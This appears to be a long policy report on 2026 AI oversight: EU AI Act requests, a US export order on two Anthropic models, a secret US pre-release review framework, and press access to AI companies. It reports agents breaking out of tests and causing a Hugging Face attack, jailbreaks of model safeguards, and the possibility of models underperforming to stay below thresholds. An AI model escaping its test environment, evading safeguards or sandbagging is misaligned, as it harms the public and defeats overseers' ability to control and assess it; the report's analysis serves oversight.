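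The Code provides for evaluators to have adequate access, and the institute's summary lists examples: activations, gradients, word probabilities, chains of thought, and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These would cover much of what Apollo has asked for. The examples don't specify how much access is appropriate for a particular test, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels. The European Commission has held a workshop to develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications. Until those are settled, developers have a lot of room to decide who counts as independent.

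Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it, while the public gets only summaries. The Act's confidentiality rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, obliges the Commission and anyone else applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code.

### The first requests, and whether the Act covers tests

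The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

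Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal dialogues.

The requests' title, "Simple request for information", is a little confusing. According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a "simple" request about certain AI systems, although it risks a fine if it gives a false answer. Article 91, which governs general-purpose models, has no such exemption, and Article 101 provides for fines on companies that don't comply, so the requests seem to be binding.

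In October the Commission began looking into the agents that had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

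This dispute matters because most of the agents in that attack ran on an internal model. If the lawyers are right, the Commission might have no power over some of the most capable models until their developers decided to sell them. The Code partly supports the Commission, since it describes risk management as covering development before release. But the Code is voluntary, and a duty to assess a model before selling it is different from a duty that covers a model the company may never sell, so a court may eventually have to decide.

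On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

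Virkkunen described information requests as the first step and an investigation as a later possibility. Her account suggests that the October step fell short of an investigation, although some news reports had called it one.

### State laws and federal proposals in the United States

American state law has relied more on disclosure than on access. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and those that do can choose the evaluators and decide what they see.

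Developers can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is better than silent redaction, although readers still have to trust the developer's description.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for annual independent audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors.

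| Route | Who picks the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | "Adequate" access | Summaries for the public; the unredacted framework for the AI Office |
| EU evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | Up to everything an employee can see | The Commission gets the results; the article requires no public report |
| California SB 53 | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever the developer allows | A public summary, with redactions described |

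The closest American proposal to the Commission's evaluation power is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before they deploy their most advanced systems. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has an inquiry into leading AI companies. The agency can generally demand documents and testimony in an investigation, but it keeps most of what it collects confidential.

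### Who can report a danger

An employee or evaluator who can't publish a concern may still be able to report it to a regulator. The AI Office's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people "professionally connected" to a provider, a phrase that seems broad enough to include a contractor or an embedded evaluator. People who report can also answer follow-up questions without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office acknowledges a report within seven working days and normally gives feedback within three months.

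Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). The directive protects contractors and self-employed people as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, mainly if the authorities failed to act in time or the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much the directive would help a researcher fired in San Francisco.

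California's law protects a narrower group. SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't cover contractors, external evaluators, or employees in other jobs who notice a problem. It also doesn't protect disclosures to an outside evaluator, so it would have helped little in the dispute over OpenAI researchers' messages to Ryan Greenblatt. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors.

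### An example: a developer objects to publication

An evaluation company might test a model under contract a week before release and find that it can guide a beginner through most of an attack on a city's water supply. The developer might then say that the report exaggerates the danger and reveals confidential details, and refuse to let the company publish it.

In the EU, one of the evaluator's staff could report the finding through the whistleblower tool if it pointed to a breach of the Act, such as a failure to address a known systemic risk. The AI Office could then demand the report from the developer, test the model and, if the danger seemed urgent, seek to stop the release. The developer would have to answer the Commission despite its contract with the evaluator. The public might not learn of any of these steps.

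If the Commission had appointed the evaluator itself, the developer would have no veto over what the Commission learned. But the evaluator would have to keep business secrets confidential.

Once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine, it has a limited power to overrule a developer's claim of secrecy. It can make the developer justify each redaction and describe the redacted material. If it decides that the information isn't confidential, or that there is an "overriding interest in its disclosure", it gives the developer a week to object. It can then issue a reasoned decision to disclose, which takes effect no sooner than a week after it notifies the developer. These rules mainly protect the rights of companies facing fines, so it's uncertain whether the Commission would use them to inform the public.

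In California, the evaluator would still need the developer's permission to publish, and SB 53 would not protect the evaluator from a lawsuit for breach of contract. The developer would have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, and could not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It could still describe the evaluator's involvement in a sentence or two and redact the method of attack. An employee on the developer's safety team who thought the summary was misleading could report it to the attorney general.

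## The June 2026 US order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from every customer the same day. The order was based on export controls, which are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the US government had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

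Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards so that the public can use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to the approved security partners in Project Glasswing. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public | Approved partners |
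| 12 June | The directive arrives at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | A second letter gives partial permission | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers | Selected US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Selected US organisations, with wider access under discussion the day before |

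The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 organisations were approved on 26 June.

The Commerce Department attached conditions when it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports that he also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

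### How a rule about nationality led to a general shutdown

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export (a "deemed export"). For example, a chip company in Texas might need a licence before showing a controlled design to a foreign engineer in its own office. Lutnick's letter applied this idea to the use of an AI model. According to a copy described in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

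The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking access from foreign countries would not have been enough, because foreign nationals in the US, such as a Canadian living in Seattle, would still have had access. It would also have unnecessarily blocked Americans travelling abroad.

This explains the withdrawal of Fable better than the withdrawal of Mythos, because Anthropic already knew which organisations were using Mythos. But most large organisations employ some foreign nationals, and each partner would have had to block their access to the model at a few hours' notice. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Andrew Reddie (2026) mentions in passing that a full shutdown may also have served a political purpose, but he gives no evidence for this.

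The letter of 26 June mostly dropped the nationality test. It listed approved organisations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own. A list of organisations is much easier to apply, but someone has to choose them, and critics told Reuters that the choice was unfair and lacked transparency. The letter also left out Fable 5, so if Anthropic followed it exactly, foreign staff could work on Mythos 5 again but not on Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards.

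### The legal basis

Commerce used what lawyers call an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one without publishing a general rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two powers that the letter cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
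- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first power before.

The weakest part of the government's legal position seems to be its treatment of remote access. Anthropic's customers send text to its servers and receive text back, but they never get the model's weights. Commerce said in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't have that power yet. This argument is weaker than the one from the opinions, because legislators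 sometimes write a bill to confirm a disputed power. The opinions are harder to rebut, although the government could argue that they concerned ordinary software, whereas a model that explains how to break into a system passes on technical knowledge.

The order was also very broad for its stated purpose. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about diversion, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

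Legion LegalTech, a San Jose software company some of whose developers are Canadians working in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act allow. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably gave Legion most of what it wanted from the court. No reported ruling has settled whether the order was lawful.

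MLex's summary mentions no free-speech claim. The order didn't forbid anyone to publish anything about the models, so it was not a prior restraint on research. An evaluator who had finished testing Fable on 11 June could still have published the results on 13 June. Someone could have argued that the order kept people from receiving lawful information, since most of what Fable produces is text. A free-speech case would probably have depended on whether a court saw the model as a source of speech or as a tool.

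### Why the government acted

The letter contains little explanation for the restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the copy Reuters saw cited the risk of military-intelligence use in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right if the letter stated the legal ground without supporting facts.

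Other explanations came from Anthropic, the presidential adviser David Sacks, and unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor and to Fox Business. The Fox Business article is *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

| Explanation | Who gave it | Evidence in public |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards | Anthropic, on the record. An unnamed person told Semafor that Amazon had informed the government | Anthropic reviewed the report and confirmed that the technique worked |
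| Amodei said the bypass was not a serious risk and refused to fix it | Sacks, in a post on X | Only Sacks's account |
| Anthropic's "recklessness" over vulnerabilities had damaged trust | An unnamed senior official | Only the official's account |
| A China-linked group had gained access to Mythos | One unnamed person, to Semafor | None. Semafor did not know which group, or how it got in |
| The government had misunderstood a minor bypass | Anthropic, on the record | Anthropic's own tests of other models |

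The Amazon report is the best-supported explanation. Anthropic agreed that the bypass technique had made Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. When it gave the same problems to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. If those tests are right, an attacker could have gotten the same help from a weaker model.

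But officials may have worried more about what else the safeguards would miss than about those particular vulnerabilities. Separate testing also gave reason for that worry. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Xander Davies, who leads adversarial testing at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable. A universal jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Davies said his team had obtained malicious answers within hours. It's unclear whether his post influenced the order.

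Three days later, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's post. It also wrote that nobody had disclosed to it even a narrower jailbreak of concern that had led to a harmful result. That is harder to reconcile with what Davies described, but he and Anthropic may have had different ideas of what counts as harmful.

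Sacks and Anthropic disagree less than their tone suggests. Both say that Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but they differ over whether Amodei refused to fix it. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence by the time the order arrived. By 30 June, the company had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A fix was evidently possible, but this doesn't show what Amodei said in the first conversation.

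The claim about China would be the most serious if true, because it would mean that Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users had failed, but it has the least support. Semafor said Mythos launched in April, so the suspicion may have concerned the earlier preview version, and Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models. The reported conditions for lifting the controls don't mention a breach.

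Some people suspected that the order was retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. The government lifted the controls quickly, which is some evidence for his account, and there is no public evidence of a direct link. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. If that is true, officials changed their minds within three days, and the arrival of Amazon's report would explain the change at least as well as retaliation would.

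### The security case and the objections

The government had reason for concern. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards prevent Fable 5 from doing the same. An official who hears that those safeguards have a flaw can't easily wait weeks for a public procedure. Publishing the details would also have helped attackers find the flaw, so a period of public silence was defensible.

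Telling Anthropic so little is much harder to defend, because a company can't fix a problem without knowing what it is. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Reuters's source said the company's technical staff met officials almost every day afterwards, so this objection applies mostly to how the order began.

Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while barring a British government tester, and a foreign intelligence service could have used an American's account. If the safeguards were faulty, it would have made more sense to suspend everyone's access until Anthropic fixed them. The order had that effect only because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written.

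More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June supporting Anthropic's position. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026), which quotes Ball, argues that a government without a clear, binding process will look as if it is choosing favourites. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, who said Amodei had brought the order on himself with "fear mongering".

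Anthropic didn't object to the government having such a power, but wanted it to come from a statute, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It also warned that a general standard of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases. That seems right if any narrow jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawal, but the government never published the standard it applied.

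Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first criterion. Companies benefit from a scale that makes most of their flaws look minor, so the scores would be more convincing if outside testers assigned some of them.

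### What happened to outside evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The Next Web reports that the institute was still evaluating the two models when the order cut off its access, but names no source. The claim is plausible, because the order made no exception for allied governments and Anthropic had withdrawn both models from all customers. The British government asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source quoted in the Telegraph who gave the request "zero chance".

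If the institute did lose access on 12 June, it could have used Fable 5 again from 1 July, about 19 days later. The length of the gap for Mythos 5 is less certain, because international partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access on 30 June. The institute was testing Anthropic agents again by August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, but the article doesn't name the models those agents used.

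Foreign academics who worked with Fable lost it for the same 19 days as everyone else. No public account describes a particular academic project that the order interrupted, or foreign staff at METR, Apollo Research or another evaluator losing access that their American colleagues kept. It is also unclear whether the organisations approved on 26 June included any evaluators. If an American evaluator was not approved, its whole staff would have had to wait.

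One outside tester, the US government's own institute CAISI, evidently kept working, since it had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones by 30 June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The public therefore had only Anthropic's summary of a test by the government that had imposed the order, and most other evaluators could not check it at the time. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes a related criticism, that a few people are increasingly deciding who may use frontier models as a matter of national security. It also points out that outside evaluators will need more access to find jailbreaks as models become more capable.

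In the settlement, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government evaluators, and computing power for government research. Independent researchers got a programme for submitting possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable to Anthropic for review.

The institute's access to new models became uncertain again in September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit that model to the institute before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations received it. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a claim by Politico's unnamed sources that the White House had asked for American testing to come before the institute's. If so, a request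 to the companies was enough to disadvantage foreign testers, without another export order. On 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited a Telegraph report that the White House was reversing its decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

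## The unpublished US framework for evaluating frontier models

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. The agencies finished the rules for the review on time and showed them to selected companies, but the government has refused to publish them.

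### What the order provides

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the agencies two tasks to complete within 60 days, by 1 August. One was to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't otherwise define that term. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

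The agencies also had to design a framework that developers could join voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to its other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. For example, a developer that planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September, while ordinary customers might not get it until November. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had asked for 90 days.

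### What the White House disclosed

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people had expected to read it. The official said the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

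The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a larger group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff took part and that only companies in the process would get the details. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Officials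 from several agencies would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release.

If this account is right, the definition may be wider than the order, whose benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order's text, yet might well count as a national security risk. The exclusion of open models is hard to explain on security grounds, since a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The government hasn't given a reason, though it may have had a good one, such as doubting that it could review open models effectively.

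It isn't publicly known whether companies may discuss the framework. The order mentions nondisclosure requirements, but these apply to the government's access to models and seem intended mainly to protect developers' secrets. The people who described the framework to Axios did so anonymously, which suggests they didn't feel free to speak openly, though sources often ask for anonymity even when no formal rule bars them from speaking.

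The effect on foreign governments' evaluators is just as uncertain. The order doesn't mention them, and Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, still listed this as unanswered on 13 October. If the framework gives the US government exclusive access for the first 30 days, that could explain the reported request that American testing come before the UK AI Security Institute's. But the request could also have been a separate decision, and nobody outside the process can check.

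### The attempt to obtain it

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked who participated, on what terms and under what legal authority. It sued on 1 September and asked for a court order requiring disclosure by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) accepts that the benchmark and thresholds are classified and doesn't ask for them.

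The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the useful content redacted. The first page revealed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved. Around the same time, Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework.

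On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. The government replied in a letter on 30 October that it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the most detailed account of the letter and its index.

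| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a secrecy rule in another law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; a secrecy rule in another law; confidential business information |

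The index lists no terms of participation for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same executive order created. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

The letter says disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", but that claim is hard to reconcile with the official's comment in August. FOIA's national security exemption applies only to properly classified records, and the official had seemed to treat the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or the official may have been speaking loosely. Either way, a judge could reasonably ask why the government can't release even one paragraph of a seven-page document that it discussed with several companies.

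The other grounds vary in strength. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director for national security purposes. A company could fairly object to competitors reading its customer list. The protection for deliberations is a stronger ground for withholding a draft order than a finished framework, because courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide policies they have adopted. But the government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents.

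### Which parts need to be secret

The administration hasn't published a full defence of the secrecy, but its best argument is for keeping the tests secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order but accepts that classifying the benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A published test also loses its value if developers train models on the answers. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has argued that national security tests could contain classified information.

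These arguments apply to some parts of the review much more than to others:

| Part | Risk of publishing it | What outsiders can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered model | A developer might design a model to fall just outside it | Tell which models the review applies to |
| Procedure | Small, apart from details such as where the government stores models | Check who decides, how long they take and whether they treat companies equally |
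| Thresholds | A developer might train a model to score just below them | Judge whether the government has set them too high or too low |
| Test items | Developers could train on them, and attackers could see what the government looks for | Check whether the tests measure the right abilities |
| Results | Details could lead attackers to vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed | Compare a developer's safety claims with the government's findings |

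The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. If the benchmark includes breaking into a copy of a power company's network, publishing the exercise could show attackers how to do it. The government could still let a few outside experts with security clearances check the tests, much as evaluators inside AI companies see material they can't publish.

Whether to keep the thresholds secret is harder to decide. A developer that knew the cut-off could deliberately make a model underperform, which outsiders find hard to detect. But participating companies presumably learn how their own models scored, so a developer could submit several versions and work out roughly where the cut-off is. Secrecy therefore offers little protection against the companies best able to exploit the threshold. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts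 the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria for classifying AI systems. The comparison is imperfect because the EU's presumption for frontier models depends on the computing power used in training, and publishing a computing threshold reveals nothing about a test.

The security argument hardly applies to the definition and the procedure. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the government should withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. But he says targeted restrictions could do this, and sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. He seems right about the definition. An attacker would learn almost nothing from it, while a small company with a promising model needs to know whether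 to expect a 30-day review. His point about criteria needs a qualification, since a detailed enough criterion would amount to a threshold or a test item.

The government could publish some results and withhold others. Publishing a list of the vulnerabilities a model had found would be dangerous until software companies fixed them. It would be much safer to publish only the dates of the testing, whether the model met the threshold and whether officials asked for changes. This might still draw attention to the models that were best at hacking, but developers already announce this themselves.

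Londoño argues that the point of an evaluation is to give people an independent reason to trust or doubt a company's claims. An unpublished result can't do that, though it can still help the government prepare its own defences, which is closer to the order's stated purpose. A company's customers therefore have little reason to be reassured by it. Protect Democracy points out in its complaint that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government already tests for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack, so they may repeat its work or miss the same problems.

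Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to rule out. According to The Next Web, the coalition that wrote to the White House argued that secrecy helps the largest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed. No public evidence shows that the government has favoured a company through the framework, but publishing the procedure and the criteria for trusted partners would make such claims much easier to test. Hickok notes that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

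### Whether the review is voluntary

The order doesn't require developers to take part and sets no penalty for refusing. It also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. But this limit covers only that section, and the order leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later, so a developer that skips the review has reason to worry about an export control letter.

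Law firms noticed the ambiguity early. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications" in its full title. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider whether to build the 30 days into their release schedules.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted limits or obligations outside the order. Anthropic promised expanded early access as part of the settlement that ended the export controls, so its participation is hard to call voluntary. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to the model's system card. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to distribute its most advanced models only to partners the government had vetted. It makes the allegation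 "on information and belief", meaning that it believes this but doesn't claim direct knowledge. The system card confirms the request, but not a formal agreement. OpenAI may have been glad to cooperate, but if the date is right, it was deciding while Anthropic's models were still under export controls or had only just come out of them.

The withheld messages begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was already approving partners before it had finished the rules. The index describes the partners as "cleared" for access before release. The government's explanation suggests that companies proposed customers and officials decided which ones could have the model, which looks a lot like a licensing system for early access.

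Conner goes further and calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in his title. Londoño makes the milder claim that it risks becoming as prescriptive as one. Their case is weaker for general release, because no published record shows the government using the framework to stop a company from releasing a model to the public. A formal licensing system would also usually give companies some protection, such as published criteria, written reasons for a refusal and a right to appeal. The executive order says it creates no enforceable rights against the government, and it is not publicly known whether the framework provides an appeal.

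The review is probably voluntary in practice for a company far from the frontier, since the government has little interest in its models. Under the order it is also voluntary for the leading developers, although they face pressure to take part. One of them could test how much choice it has by declining the review and releasing a covered model anyway, but it would risk a repeat of what happened to Anthropic in June.

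## What AI companies tell reporters and the public

Reporters have less power over AI companies than evaluators or regulators do. Unlike METR, they have no contract that gives them access, and unlike the European Commission, they can't demand documents. They rely on interviews the company grants, employees who talk without permission, and what the company publishes. A company can influence all three without asking anyone to drop a story.

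### Interviews, refusals and leak inquiries

A company can choose which writers to help. When several books about OpenAI were about to come out in 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had taken part in only two of them, the ones by Keach Hagey and Ashlee Vance. A writer who gets this help may learn things that nobody else can, but also has reason to worry about losing that access.

An AI company can also refuse to comment. The reporter can still publish, but without the company's corrections or its side of the story. OpenAI refused to comment to the technology reporter Karen Hao for three years.

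In a leak inquiry, a company tries to identify a reporter's sources. OpenAI opened one in September 2026 after The Information's story about Astra, and dismissed three researchers at the end of it. Even if the company identifies nobody, an inquiry may make employees less willing to talk to reporters.

### Karen Hao's reporting on OpenAI

Hao visited OpenAI in 2019 for MIT Technology Review. Cadwalladr (2026), who interviewed her about the visit, describes her as one of the first journalists to get inside the company. OpenAI then presented itself as an idealistic and transparent research nonprofit, according to The Nation (2025), so letting a reporter in fitted its public image.

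Hao's article, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, came out in February 2020. It drew on three days at OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews. Many of the current and former staff she quoted wanted anonymity because they weren't authorised to speak or feared retaliation. She found that OpenAI was more secretive and competitive than its public statements suggested. The Nation credits her with anticipating the company's turn towards commerce.

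In her book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao describes an email that Altman sent to staff after the article appeared. He called the article bad but not catastrophic, and accepted that it was fair to criticise the gap between OpenAI's image and reality. But he considered the leak of internal documents the most serious issue, and said the company was already investigating it. OpenAI then stopped speaking to Hao.

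OpenAI rebuffed Hao again when she was writing *Empire of AI*. In his post about the two authors OpenAI had helped, Altman added, without naming anyone, that some people were set on twisting things. The full title of *'Empire of AI' author on OpenAI's cult of AGI* (2025), an interview with Hao, accuses Altman of trying to discredit her book.

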